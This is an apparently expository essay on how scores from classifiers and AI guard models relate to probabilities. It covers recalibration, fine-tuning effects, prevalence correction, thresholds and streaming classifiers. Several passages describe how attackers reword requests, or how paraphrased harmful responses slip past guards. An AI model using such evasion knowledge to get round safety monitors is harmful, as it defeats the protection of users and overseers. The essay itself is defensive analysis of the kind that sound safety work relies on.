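This helps explain how calibration has changed over time. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that small neural networks were well calibrated, but Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the much larger image classifiers of the time were not. Newer image classifiers and language models are often well calibrated again. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the networks of 2017 fitted small datasets completely, whereas newer ones train on so much data that lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new data.

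The optimiser can also get stuck in a local minimum. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) points out that two strictly proper losses with the same ideal solution can have different local minima. In its example, a small model predicts a mean and a spread, and the mean gets stuck at a wrong value. Training with one loss then widens the spread, so that the predicted ranges still contain the truth about as often as they should. Training with the other loss barely adjusts the spread, because that loss hardly changes with it there.

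### Repairing the scores after training

If a re-mapping of the scores would lower the loss, the developer can fit one on held-out data, which the network didn't see in training. Temperature scaling can only divide the unbounded score v by a constant. Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid, can also shift the score, to av + b. Isotonic regression, another common method, can fit any function that never decreases as the score rises. The table shows which errors each method can correct, given enough held-out data.

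| Method | Log-odds twice too large | Class weight of 7/3 | Logistic regression example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes | No | No |
| Platt scaling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isotonic regression | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a class weight of 7/3, the running request scores 0.5. Its unbounded score is then 0, so dividing it by a temperature leaves it at 0. Platt scaling can restore the 0.3 by subtracting log(7/3). But in the logistic regression example, av + b is another straight line in x, and training has already found the best one. Platt scaling therefore returns the same miscalibrated scores, while isotonic regression finds the correct values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

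Isotonic regression needs more data because it can fit chance patterns. If the ten highest-scoring held-out requests all happen to be harmful, it assigns a probability of 1 to every score in their range or above. A single harmless request that later scores there then has infinite cross-entropy. Isotonic regression also maps ranges of scores to the same value, which creates ties.

None of these methods can separate requests that have the same score or reorder requests that the network ranked wrongly. They can't correct wrong labels either, because they learn from the labels in the held-out data.

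The developer should choose the re-mapping by minimising a proper loss. Dividing by a positive temperature never moves a score across one half, so every temperature gives the same number of wrong decisions at that threshold. Absolute error would favour a temperature near zero for requests like the running example, pushing their scores to 0. If the developer minimised ECE alone, a flexible re-mapping could reach zero by giving every request the base rate. A strictly proper loss penalises both miscalibration and lost information.

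The temperature must be fitted on held-out data because a network that has memorised its training labels classifies almost all the training examples correctly. The best temperature for those examples would make the scores even more extreme.

### Language models after fine-tuning

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train it with cross-entropy on large amounts of text to produce a base model. To turn the base model into an assistant, they usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which applies cross-entropy to example answers. They often continue with reinforcement learning, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Neither reinforcement learning nor DPO minimises a proper loss on the answers, and right-or-wrong rewards push probabilities towards 0 and 1.

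Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the 2023 theory to whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The theory predicts good calibration if the model was trained with cross-entropy and can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Such a model could have learned during training to make a whole group of answers more or less likely wherever this would reduce the loss.

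In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, and size made little difference. Many of the fine-tuned assistants were overconfident. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were underconfident, because the most common answer was usually right even when it made up a modest share of the samples. This fits the theory, since a model that needs to reason can't predict its answer in advance. In a comparison of three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the version trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

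Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. On average, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 68 to 72 per cent but also raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Using the chat format raised ECE further, to 0.22. ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.08 for the largest Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.38 for the smallest Gemma model. When they asked a model whether an answer was true, its confidence was on average 16 percentage points higher if they presented the answer as the model's own rather than the user's.

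These released assistants had been through several stages of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which stage caused the damage. Two experiments applied the stages separately, but both started from already fine-tuned models. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven tasks. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice question set, and also tested them on a similar set, OpenBookQA. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method.

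| ECE on | Before | Supervised | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, one model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA, average of three models | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 | not tested |
| OpenBookQA, average of three models | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 | not tested |

Supervised fine-tuning repaired most of the miscalibration, as expected from cross-entropy. GRPO and DPO didn't make ECE worse, although Xie and colleagues describe them as degrading the reliability of the confidences. Both papers attribute the small improvements to higher accuracy, since confidences that stay near 1 are closer to the accuracy when more answers are right. The experiments are therefore good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can restore calibration, but only weak evidence that reinforcement learning destroyed it. In the experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, the loss wasn't the only difference, because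 the GRPO models also wrote out their reasoning while the supervised models answered directly.

Calibration made a practical difference when Xie and colleagues had the model look up information whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the original model's lookup rate rose only from 25 to 31 per cent, because few of its confidence scores were between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the lookup rate rose from 2 to 84 per cent over the same range.

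Other studies found that supervised fine-tuning harms calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report that calibration worsened significantly after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow many kinds of requests. Label smoothing helped, but much less in some settings. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports similar harm across languages and suggests that it occurs because the training examples differ from the test questions. That would reconcile these findings with the table, where the supervised models were trained on the test tasks or very similar ones. Training with cross-entropy does not push a model toward calibration on questions unlike its training data.

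Even a reward with the right optimum can fail to teach a model the right score if the model never outputs that score. The Brier reward described earlier is highest when a model outputs its true chance of being correct. But Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models almost always output one of a few high confidences. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples, so a model that almost never outputs a confidence of 30 per cent gets almost no training signal towards it. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models a wider, calibrated range of confidences. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this reduced calibration error with little change in accuracy.

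## What the score of a request classifier means

Many guard models are language models fine-tuned to write a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", on a complete request or response. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of "unsafe" at the start of the verdict can serve as the score.

### Reading a score from the verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard of this kind that Meta released with open weights. Its input contains a written policy, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The policy is a numbered list of forbidden categories with a description of each. The guard first writes "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token. If it writes "unsafe", it then lists the categories the text violates.

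A little probability usually goes to other tokens. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, remove it by comparing only the two verdicts. If z₁ is the unbounded number that the model computes for "unsafe" and z₀ is the one for "safe", the score is

e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₀)),

which is the sigmoid of z₁ − z₀. If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.27, "safe" 0.63 and all other tokens 0.10, the score is 0.27/0.90 = 0.3. Some guards answer "yes" or "no" instead. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, computes scores in the same way for both kinds, in a comparison that includes ShieldGemma, a guard built on Google's Gemma models.

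The loss for fine-tuning on text sums the cross-entropy over the tokens in the correct output, and the verdict's part of that sum is the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no label. The ideal score is therefore the probability that the training label is "unsafe", given everything in the input.

### Whose verdict the score predicts

Llama Guard's labels came from Meta's in-house red team, which normally looks for ways to make models misbehave. The team labelled 13,997 requests from a dataset collected by Anthropic, along with responses from a Llama model. The guard's scores therefore estimate that team's verdicts.

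The ideal score also depends on the policy in the input. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted every category that the text violated from the policy and changed the label to "safe". The same request can therefore have an ideal score of 0.3 under one policy and 0 under another. A developer can write her own categories into the input, but if the training data had no labels for them, the loss doesn't determine the score, which then depends on how the guard generalises from the policies it was trained on.

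A score for a response may also depend too much on the request. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63 per cent after safe requests and 16 per cent after unsafe ones, although a blank response can't harm anyone. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, attached the same harmless response to a safe request and to an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the response 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe request. For ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for requests and responses, the difference was close to zero. Guards probably learn this dependence because harmful responses in training data mostly follow harmful requests, so relying on the request can give a fairly low loss.

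### Scores from moderation services

Developers can instead send text to a moderation service, such as Google's Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation endpoint. These services return scores between 0 and 1, usually one per category. Inan and colleagues treat these scores as probabilities, but Liu and colleagues left the services out of their calibration tests because such scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

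A request classifier's score estimates the probability of a label only if the provider trained the classifier with a strictly proper loss or recalibrated it afterwards. Even then, the score estimates the probability that the provider's reviewers would give the request that label under the provider's policy.

Inan and colleagues score each text by its highest category score, which can be lower than the probability that the text violates at least one rule. Suppose a request has a probability of 0.3 of violating the rule on violence and 0.3 of violating the rule on weapons. The highest score is 0.3, but the probability of at least one violation could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how often the two occur together. A customer who needs a probability can estimate one by labeling a sample of her own traffic and using it to fit a conversion from scores to probabilities.

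### Correcting for how rare harm is

Forty-eight per cent of the requests that Meta's red team labelled were unsafe. In ordinary use, perhaps one request in a thousand is harmful. A classifier trained on an even mix therefore gives scores that are far too high for ordinary use, even if its training was perfect.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by how many times more common such requests are among harmful requests than among harmless ones. In an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, the odds before reading are 1, so a score of 0.9 means that such requests are nine times as common among the harmful ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the odds before reading are 1/999 and the odds after reading are 9/999, a probability of about 0.9 per cent.

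For a training share π₀ and a deployment share π, the general formula is

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) · [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)],

where q is the score and p is the corrected probability. The table assumes an even training mix.

| Score | 10% of traffic harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
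| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Subtracting log 999, about 6.9, from the unbounded score z₁ − z₀ corrects the last column. This correction has the same form as the one for a class weight, but rounding loses even more information here, because a score recorded as 1.00 could correspond to almost any probability above 0.17.

### When more than the class shares change

The formula allows the shares of harmful and harmless requests to differ between training and deployment, but it assumes that the mix of requests within each class stays the same. For real guards, this mix changes in both classes.

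Developers often choose harmless training examples because they resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a developer's report on its own guard, describes building a harmless counterpart for each of its harmful subcategories, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Such pairs train a guard not to rely on alarming words. But most ordinary traffic is requests for recipes, emails and code, which the guard will score near 0. Suppose only a tenth of harmless traffic resembles the harmless training examples. Harmless requests that score 0.9 are then ten times rarer than the formula assumes, and a request with that score has about an 8 per cent probability of being harmful, instead of 0.9 per cent.

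Attackers create errors in the other direction, making the scores understate the risk. Suppose that in training, 5 per cent of harmful requests and 90 per cent of harmless ones scored below 0.1. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the formula gives about one harmful request in 18,000 among these low-scoring requests. Suppose attackers then reword their requests until a further 50 per cent of harmful requests score below 0.1, for a total of 55 per cent. The true figure becomes about one in 1,600, eleven times as high. No constant shift can correct this, because the attackers have moved harmful requests from high scores to low ones. An attacker who tries hundreds of wordings also raises the share of harmful traffic while the attack lasts.

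The safest remedy for harmless requests is to use labelled deployment traffic to estimate the conversion. This helps less against attackers, who can change their wording after the developer has collected the labels.

### Two ways to set a threshold

A developer can derive the threshold from the costs of mistakes, as shown earlier. If a false alarm costs c_FP and a miss costs c_FN, she should block a request when its probability of harm, p, satisfies

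p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

This rule requires the true probability that a request is harmful in deployment. The next table converts the rule into a threshold on the score of a guard trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests. It applies when one request in a thousand is harmful in deployment and the formula's assumption holds.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Block when p exceeds | Threshold on the score |
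|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.996 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

So a developer who keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 acts as if one miss were as bad as 999 false alarms. That may be reasonable for instructions to make a weapon, but hardly for insults.

A developer can instead decide what share of ordinary requests the guard may refuse. If she allows 1 per cent, she can score 100,000 recent requests and set the threshold at the 1,000th highest score. She needs no labels if harmful requests are rare enough. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the sample contains about 100 harmful requests, so at least about 900 of the 1,000 blocked requests are harmless and the false-alarm rate is between 0.9 and 1 per cent. But if she allows only 0.1 per cent, all 100 blocked requests could be harmful, so someone would have to read the highest-scoring requests before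 she sets the threshold.

This method uses only the order of the scores, so neither a prevalence correction nor a temperature changes which requests the guard blocks. Lek and colleagues cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma as the method's basis. By this lemma, among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, the one that catches the most harmful requests ranks all requests by how much more likely they are under the harmful class than under the harmless one. The true label probability gives the same order. Tied scores cause trouble, as with the reasoning guard whose scores were almost all 0 or 1.

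The cost rule is defensible when the developer has recent labels from her own traffic and can estimate how bad each kind of error is. These conditions often hold when the classifier sends requests to human reviewers, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time and the reviewers' verdicts supply new labels. The rule is hard to defend for a public chatbot under attack, where the probability at a given score can change within a day.

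A permitted refusal rate suits that case better. Attackers can reword their own requests but can't change the scores of other people's harmless ones, so the false-alarm rate stays roughly where the developer set it. But this doesn't limit misses. Recall could fall close to zero while the number of blocked requests barely changes, so the developer still needs to test the guard against new attacks. The rate is also an average over all users, and the refusals may fall mostly on nurses, novelists and security researchers.

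Choosing a refusal rate still involves a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the 1 per cent limit puts the threshold at a score of 0.9, and the prevalence formula holds, the developer is blocking requests with as little as a 0.9 per cent chance of harm. That makes sense only if a miss is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm.

### How well calibrated guards are

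Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on public benchmarks. The average expected calibration error (ECE) per model ranged from 0.14 to 0.29 on requests and from 0.11 to 0.28 on responses. On one large benchmark, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90 per cent.

Liu and colleagues calculate ECE as the other guard studies below do, by comparing accuracy with the confidence in the verdict, which is q for "unsafe" and 1 − q for "safe". This version can miss a constant bias. Suppose a guard scores half of all requests 0.2 and half 0.8, while the true probabilities of a harmful label are 0.1 and 0.7. Its confidence is always 0.8. It is right 90 per cent of the time on the first half and 70 per cent on the second, which averages to 80 per cent, so its ECE is zero although every score is 0.1 too high. A developer who needs a probability of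 harm should compare the score itself with the frequency of harmful labels.

The share of harmful requests in a dataset also affects these measurements. Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.09 on OpenAI's moderation dataset but 0.68 on HarmBench's requests, which are all harmful. Even a guard that gave the true label probabilities would seem miscalibrated on HarmBench, because every request it scored 0.7 would be harmful. WildGuard showed the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 0.34 on OpenAI's dataset and 0.06 on HarmBench.

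One repair that Liu and colleagues tried, contextual calibration, shows why no single shift can fix both. It measures a guard's verdict on a blank input and shifts all scores to cancel any bias in that verdict. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5 per cent probability of being safe, so the method raises its scores for "unsafe". This reduced WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench from 0.063 to 0.001 but increased it on OpenAI's dataset from 0.34 to 0.59.

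Liu and colleagues also found that WildGuard had an ECE of 0.35 on requests that attackers had disguised to get past safeguards, despite an F1 score of 92.8 per cent. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.) They present this result as a reason to doubt the guard's reliability, but overconfidence can explain only part of the ECE. An F1 that high implies an error rate of at most 13.4 per cent, and overconfident verdicts can't add more to ECE than the error rate. At least 0.21 of the 0.35 must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

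### Balanced tests and costs

Hu's benchmark avoids datasets with only one class. It takes about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and gives every model the same items. Hu compared six general language models with four guards, leaving out the benchmark on everyday morality because guards aren't designed for it.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
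|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks. Excluding those two guard-benchmark pairs, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, still well below the general models' average. One would expect this from training with cross-entropy on safety labels, although the guards also differ from the general models in other ways.

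ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories, but its policy covers only four types of harm, so many of these misses may be correct verdicts under that policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* similarly complains that moderation datasets often reflect their source's labelling policy rather than the policy of the system where the guard will run. It also attributes most of its guard's apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels, a claim that someone other than the developer needs to check.

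A low ECE doesn't mean that a model makes few costly mistakes. Of the five general models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, and the highest miss rate, 54 per cent. To compare models by cost, Hu uses

(1 − π) · (false-alarm rate) + π · λ · (miss rate),

where π is the share of harmful traffic and λ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. With one harmful request in a thousand and the guards' rates above, having no guard at all is cheapest when λ is below about 73. Llama Guard 3 is cheapest from there to about 350, and WildGuard from there to about 8,000, after which it would be cheaper to block everything. These figures exaggerate the cost of using a guard, because the harmless test items include many that look harmful and would be rare in ordinary traffic. The developer could also move each guard's threshold.

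### Scoring the text under each label

Lek and colleagues reversed the usual question. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, measures how well each label explains the text, using a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words in any order. It hides about 15 per cent of the words in the text it is judging and computes how probable those words are, first with the label "unsafe" in view and then with "safe". It does this for three random choices of hidden words per label. The unbounded score is the estimated difference

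log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

On an even mix of safe and unsafe text, this difference is the log-odds that the text is unsafe. A developer can get the log-odds for another mix by adding log(π/(1 − π)). Lek and colleagues trained the guard on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Their loss was cross-entropy on the sigmoid of the difference, plus a term that rewards accurate reconstruction. The score therefore has the same target as a verdict token's score would have on that mix.

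LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875 across seven datasets. Lek and colleagues highlight the contrast with Qwen3Guard (0.138), but Llama Guard 3 was much closer (0.095). LLaDA-Guard had a clearer lead over Llama Guard 3 in average cross-entropy (0.33 against 0.47), which suggests that it makes fewer extreme mistakes. LLaDA-Guard's ECE varied widely, from 0.02 on one set of responses to 0.16 on OpenAI's dataset.

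They also measured the rate of confident errors, which is the share of all examples that a guard misclassifies with a confidence above 90 per cent. LLaDA-Guard had a low rate, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher. The measure is useful because a developer is unlikely to send such cases to a human. But a calibrated guard makes confident errors too. If 80 per cent of its verdicts have a confidence of 95 per cent, 5 per cent of those verdicts will be wrong, which is 4 per cent of all examples.

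It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the reversed question. When Lek and colleagues had the same network predict the verdict directly, its average F1 fell from 86 to 79 per cent, but they report no calibration figures for that comparison. The network had also been trained for reconstruction, which puts direct verdicts at a disadvantage.

ECE values from different papers aren't safe to compare. For Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.145 and Lek and colleagues measured 0.077. Different instructions to the model or different bins could cause this gap.

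### Different scores for the same meaning

If reviewers respond only to what a text means, two texts with the same meaning have the same label probability, and an ideal guard gives them the same score. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Both are refusals, so at least one score must be badly wrong.

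They tested six guards on responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about prejudice against groups. A small language model paraphrased each response and removed paraphrases that it classified as having a different meaning. When a guard had given the original at least a 0.75 probability of being safe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. When it had given the original at most 0.25, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict in 36 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the guard. This suggests that rewording a harmful response can often get it past a guard, even without a deliberate attack.

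The second range is less certain than it looks. An item counts as changed if any one of its paraphrases gets a different verdict, so larger sets of paraphrases give higher rates. The filter also accepted some poor matches. Of the pairs it accepted from a standard set of sentence pairs, people had rated only 64 per cent very similar, although a stricter confidence threshold raised this to 83 per cent or more. Some paraphrases also changed the tone. One turned a stiff sentence about people being required to return to their "national jurisdictions" into "They should go back to their own country", and reviewers might reasonably label the two differently.

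Refusals that people wrote and checked by hand give cleaner evidence. Across many conversations, Llama Guard 3 gave the reply "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average probability of 0.98 of being safe, but in at least one conversation it scored that reply 0.99 lower than a standard refusal. Large errors of this kind were rare, so they would barely change an average such as ECE.

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. The loss was the absolute difference between each score and a common target calculated from the guard's own scores. On BeaverTails, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.18 for the larger Llama Guard 3 model, but rose from 0.09 to 0.13 for the larger Granite Guardian model, which had been much better calibrated before fine-tuning. The mixed result is unsurprising because the loss contains no safety labels, and a guard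 that gave every text the same score would minimise it. The loss can make scores more consistent, but it can't by itself move them towards the label probability.

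## What the score of an unfinished response means

AI systems usually display a response while generating it. If a guard model scores only the complete response, the system must either delay the response or let the user read harmful text before removing it. A streaming classifier scores every prefix, so the system can stop the response as soon as a score passes the threshold. But the training data often has only one label for each complete response, so the developer has to choose a training target for the earlier scores.

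Suppose many training responses begin with the same harmless opening, ten tokens of general chemistry. Half of them have a harmful ending and half have a harmless one. Each ending is 90 tokens long, and its first token shows which kind it is. The score for the opening could reasonably be 0.5, the chance that the response will turn out harmful, or 0, the chance that it already contains something harmful.

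### The same label at every position

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an output classifier that Anthropic built to stop responses about weapons of mass destruction. It is a language model with an extra output that gives a score after each token. For a response with label y, the loss is

λ · (next-token loss) + Σₜ CE(y, pₜ),

where pₜ is the score after t tokens and CE is cross-entropy. The next-token loss, the usual one for training a language model, acts as a regulariser and doesn't involve the scores.

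Every position gets the label of the complete response. Half the copies of the opening carry the label 1, so the best score at each of the opening's ten tokens is 0.5. At the first token of the ending, the best score becomes 0 or 1. In general, the best score is the probability that the complete response will be harmful, given the text so far.

That chance depends on which model writes the rest of the response. Sharma and colleagues generated their training responses with a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and they filtered out accidental refusals. If the deployed model turned harmful after this opening only 1% of the time, the right score would be 0.01, but a classifier trained on the even split would still give 0.5.

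The loss above is a sum over tokens. A developer might instead average over the tokens of each response, so that long responses don't dominate training. With whole-response labels, this changes the ideal score whenever harmful and harmless responses differ in length. If the harmful responses were three times as long, each of their tokens would count a third as much as a token in a harmless response, and the ideal score for the opening would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

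### The running maximum

Once the system has stopped a response, it can't take the decision back. Sharma and colleagues therefore also use the highest score so far as the prediction at each position. This running maximum can only rise, so the classifier should raise it only when it is confident that the whole response will be harmful. They report that it improves performance but can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring position receives a gradient. They start with the direct scores and phase the maximum in:

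pₜ = (1 − ω)·sₜ + ω·max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where sₜ is the direct score and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

The effect on the ideal score follows from the formula, although the calculation here isn't from the paper. Take an opening of one token with score u, followed by n more tokens. If the ending is harmful, the opening costs −log u and the later positions cost nothing, because the maximum can rise to 1. If the ending is harmless, the maximum can't fall below u, so all n + 1 positions cost −log(1 − u). The average is smallest when

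1/u = (n + 1)/(1 − u), which gives u = 1/(n + 2).

By the same argument, the best score for an opening of m tokens followed by n more is m/(2m + n). With ten tokens in the opening and 90 after it, the best score is 10/110, or 0.09. Halfway through the phase-in, at ω = 0.5, it is 0.16.

More generally, the running maximum multiplies the odds of eventual harm by m/(m + n), as a class weight of that size would. Only the length of the harmless ending matters. With a 0.5 chance of harm, the opening's best score would be 0.25 if the harmless ending had 20 tokens and 0.01 if it had 990. A developer could undo an ordinary class weight, but to undo this one she would need to know how long the response was going to be.

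The rationale for this dependence is that stopping a long harmless response at its opening withholds more useful text than stopping a short one. But the dependence also means one threshold treats equally risky short answers and long essays differently.

### Weighting the highest scores

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replace the first stage of the system with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model already computes while it writes. This costs almost nothing to run. During training, they average the probe's unbounded score over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't flag a response. Call this average zₜ. The loss is

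Σₜ wₜ · CE(y, sigmoid(zₜ)), with wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/τ),

where k runs over all the scored positions. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the score is highest. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1. As τ grows, the weights become equal, and the loss becomes the ordinary average cross-entropy.

They justify the weights with an example like the one above. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for a shared opening to 0.5, which they consider wrong because the opening itself is harmless. With the weights, a position with a low score hardly counts, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty when harm follows later. A confident false alarm in a harmless response gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one flag blocks everything after it. They reject weights based on the absolute value of the score because those would again penalise confident harmless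 scores before the harm appears.

A short calculation, again not from the paper, shows where the minimum is, which the example doesn't establish. In a harmless response, the position with the highest score has at least an average share of the weight, so the loss can approach zero only if every score approaches 0, including those for the opening. In a harmful response, the loss approaches zero when the scores for the ending approach 1, because they then take almost all the weight. The two losses can approach zero together, so minimizing the total loss pushes the scores for the opening toward 0.

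The argument doesn't depend on how often each ending occurs. An opening that led to harm 99 times in 100 would also have a best score of 0, provided the ending made the harm recognisable. The score therefore reflects whether harm has already appeared. Real probes can't reach 0 or 1 exactly, but the best score for the opening is still close to 0. If the probe could reach only 0.99 on harmful endings and 0.01 on harmless ones, it would be about 0.005.

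Reviewers can disagree even about a complete response. If three in ten would call it harmful, the loss is smallest when the highest score in the response is 0.3. That highest score therefore estimates the probability that the complete response is labeled harmful, but the loss doesn't determine where in the response it should occur. One very high score anywhere in a harmful ending is enough, so the loss alone doesn't favor flagging the first harmful token over the last. Averaging over tokens also adds a delay. If the raw score jumps from −5 to 5 when harm begins, the average over 16 tokens reaches zero only after eight harmful tokens.

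Cunningham and colleagues tested the loss on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful answers. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe trained with neither the weights nor the averaging missed the largest number of harmful responses. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, including against the running maximum with and without the phase-in. With both, about 1.4 per cent of the exchanges produced a harmful response that the probe didn't flag. This is good evidence that a probe trained with the loss ranks responses well at a strict limit on false alarms. Because a flag at any point counted as a success, the test doesn't show when in a response the probe flags it.

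Most of these probes were trained on soft labels, the scores another classifier gave to each complete exchange. Cunningham and colleagues report that hard labels led to similar performance. One would expect this if the two kinds of label agree on average, since cross-entropy is linear in the label and the weights don't depend on the label.

When the probe marks an exchange as suspicious, the production system runs a second classifier on it. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's unbounded score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. The sigmoid of this sum need not be a probability of anything, but that doesn't matter for a threshold set by refusal rate. In a month of production traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries.

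### Sampling how a response could continue

A developer can also estimate the chance of eventual harm directly, by having language models finish the same prefix several times. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predict, Don't React* to train StreamGuard, which reads only text and so works with any model. For each chosen prefix, they sampled four continuations from each of four language models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. An existing guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored the 16 completed responses for harm. They used the average score as a soft label for the prefix and trained StreamGuard on these labels with cross-entropy. The last position of each response kept its ordinary label.

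For the opening in the example, about eight of the 16 continuations would be harmful, so the target would be close to 0.5. Cross-entropy on whole-response labels gives the same score. Kavumba and colleagues nevertheless present theirs as a different kind of target. They write that copying the final label to every prefix would wrongly mark generic beginnings such as "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe response.

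That is true of a single training example but not of the minimiser, because cross-entropy averages over all the responses that begin with "The", including a great many harmless ones. If the continuations come from the same distribution as the training responses, and the same judge labels both, the two methods have the same ideal score.

The two kinds of label differ in variance. For the opening, a single whole-response label is 0 or 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of 16 independent labels has a standard deviation of 0.125. This matters most for long prefixes, which usually occur only once in a training set. A network that can memorise its training examples may learn a score of 1 for such a prefix from its one label. If it were trained on an average of 16 labels, it would memorise a number near the true value instead. The complaint about "The" is therefore better understood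 as a complaint about overfitting. It is weakest for generic beginnings, which occur so often that their labels average out anyway.

To achieve the lower variance, each target needs 16 generated continuations and 16 judgements. The same resources could produce 16 new complete responses, each of which would supply a label for all of its positions. Training StreamGuard's own network on whole-response labels, with equal resources, would show which use of them is better. Kavumba and colleagues found one way to reduce the work: adding targets at only some tokens, such as every eighth, hardly changed the results.

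In practice the two ideal scores differ, because the continuations don't come from the model that wrote the training response or from the one that StreamGuard will monitor in deployment. The choice of sampling model affects the results. With continuations from one Llama model alone, StreamGuard stopped 93.8 per cent of harmful responses in time, with a false-positive rate of 5.2 per cent. With continuations from one Qwen model alone, the figures were 85.9 and 4.4 per cent. One explanation is that the Llama model continued more prefixes harmfully, which would raise the targets.

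### Average, median, maximum or minimum

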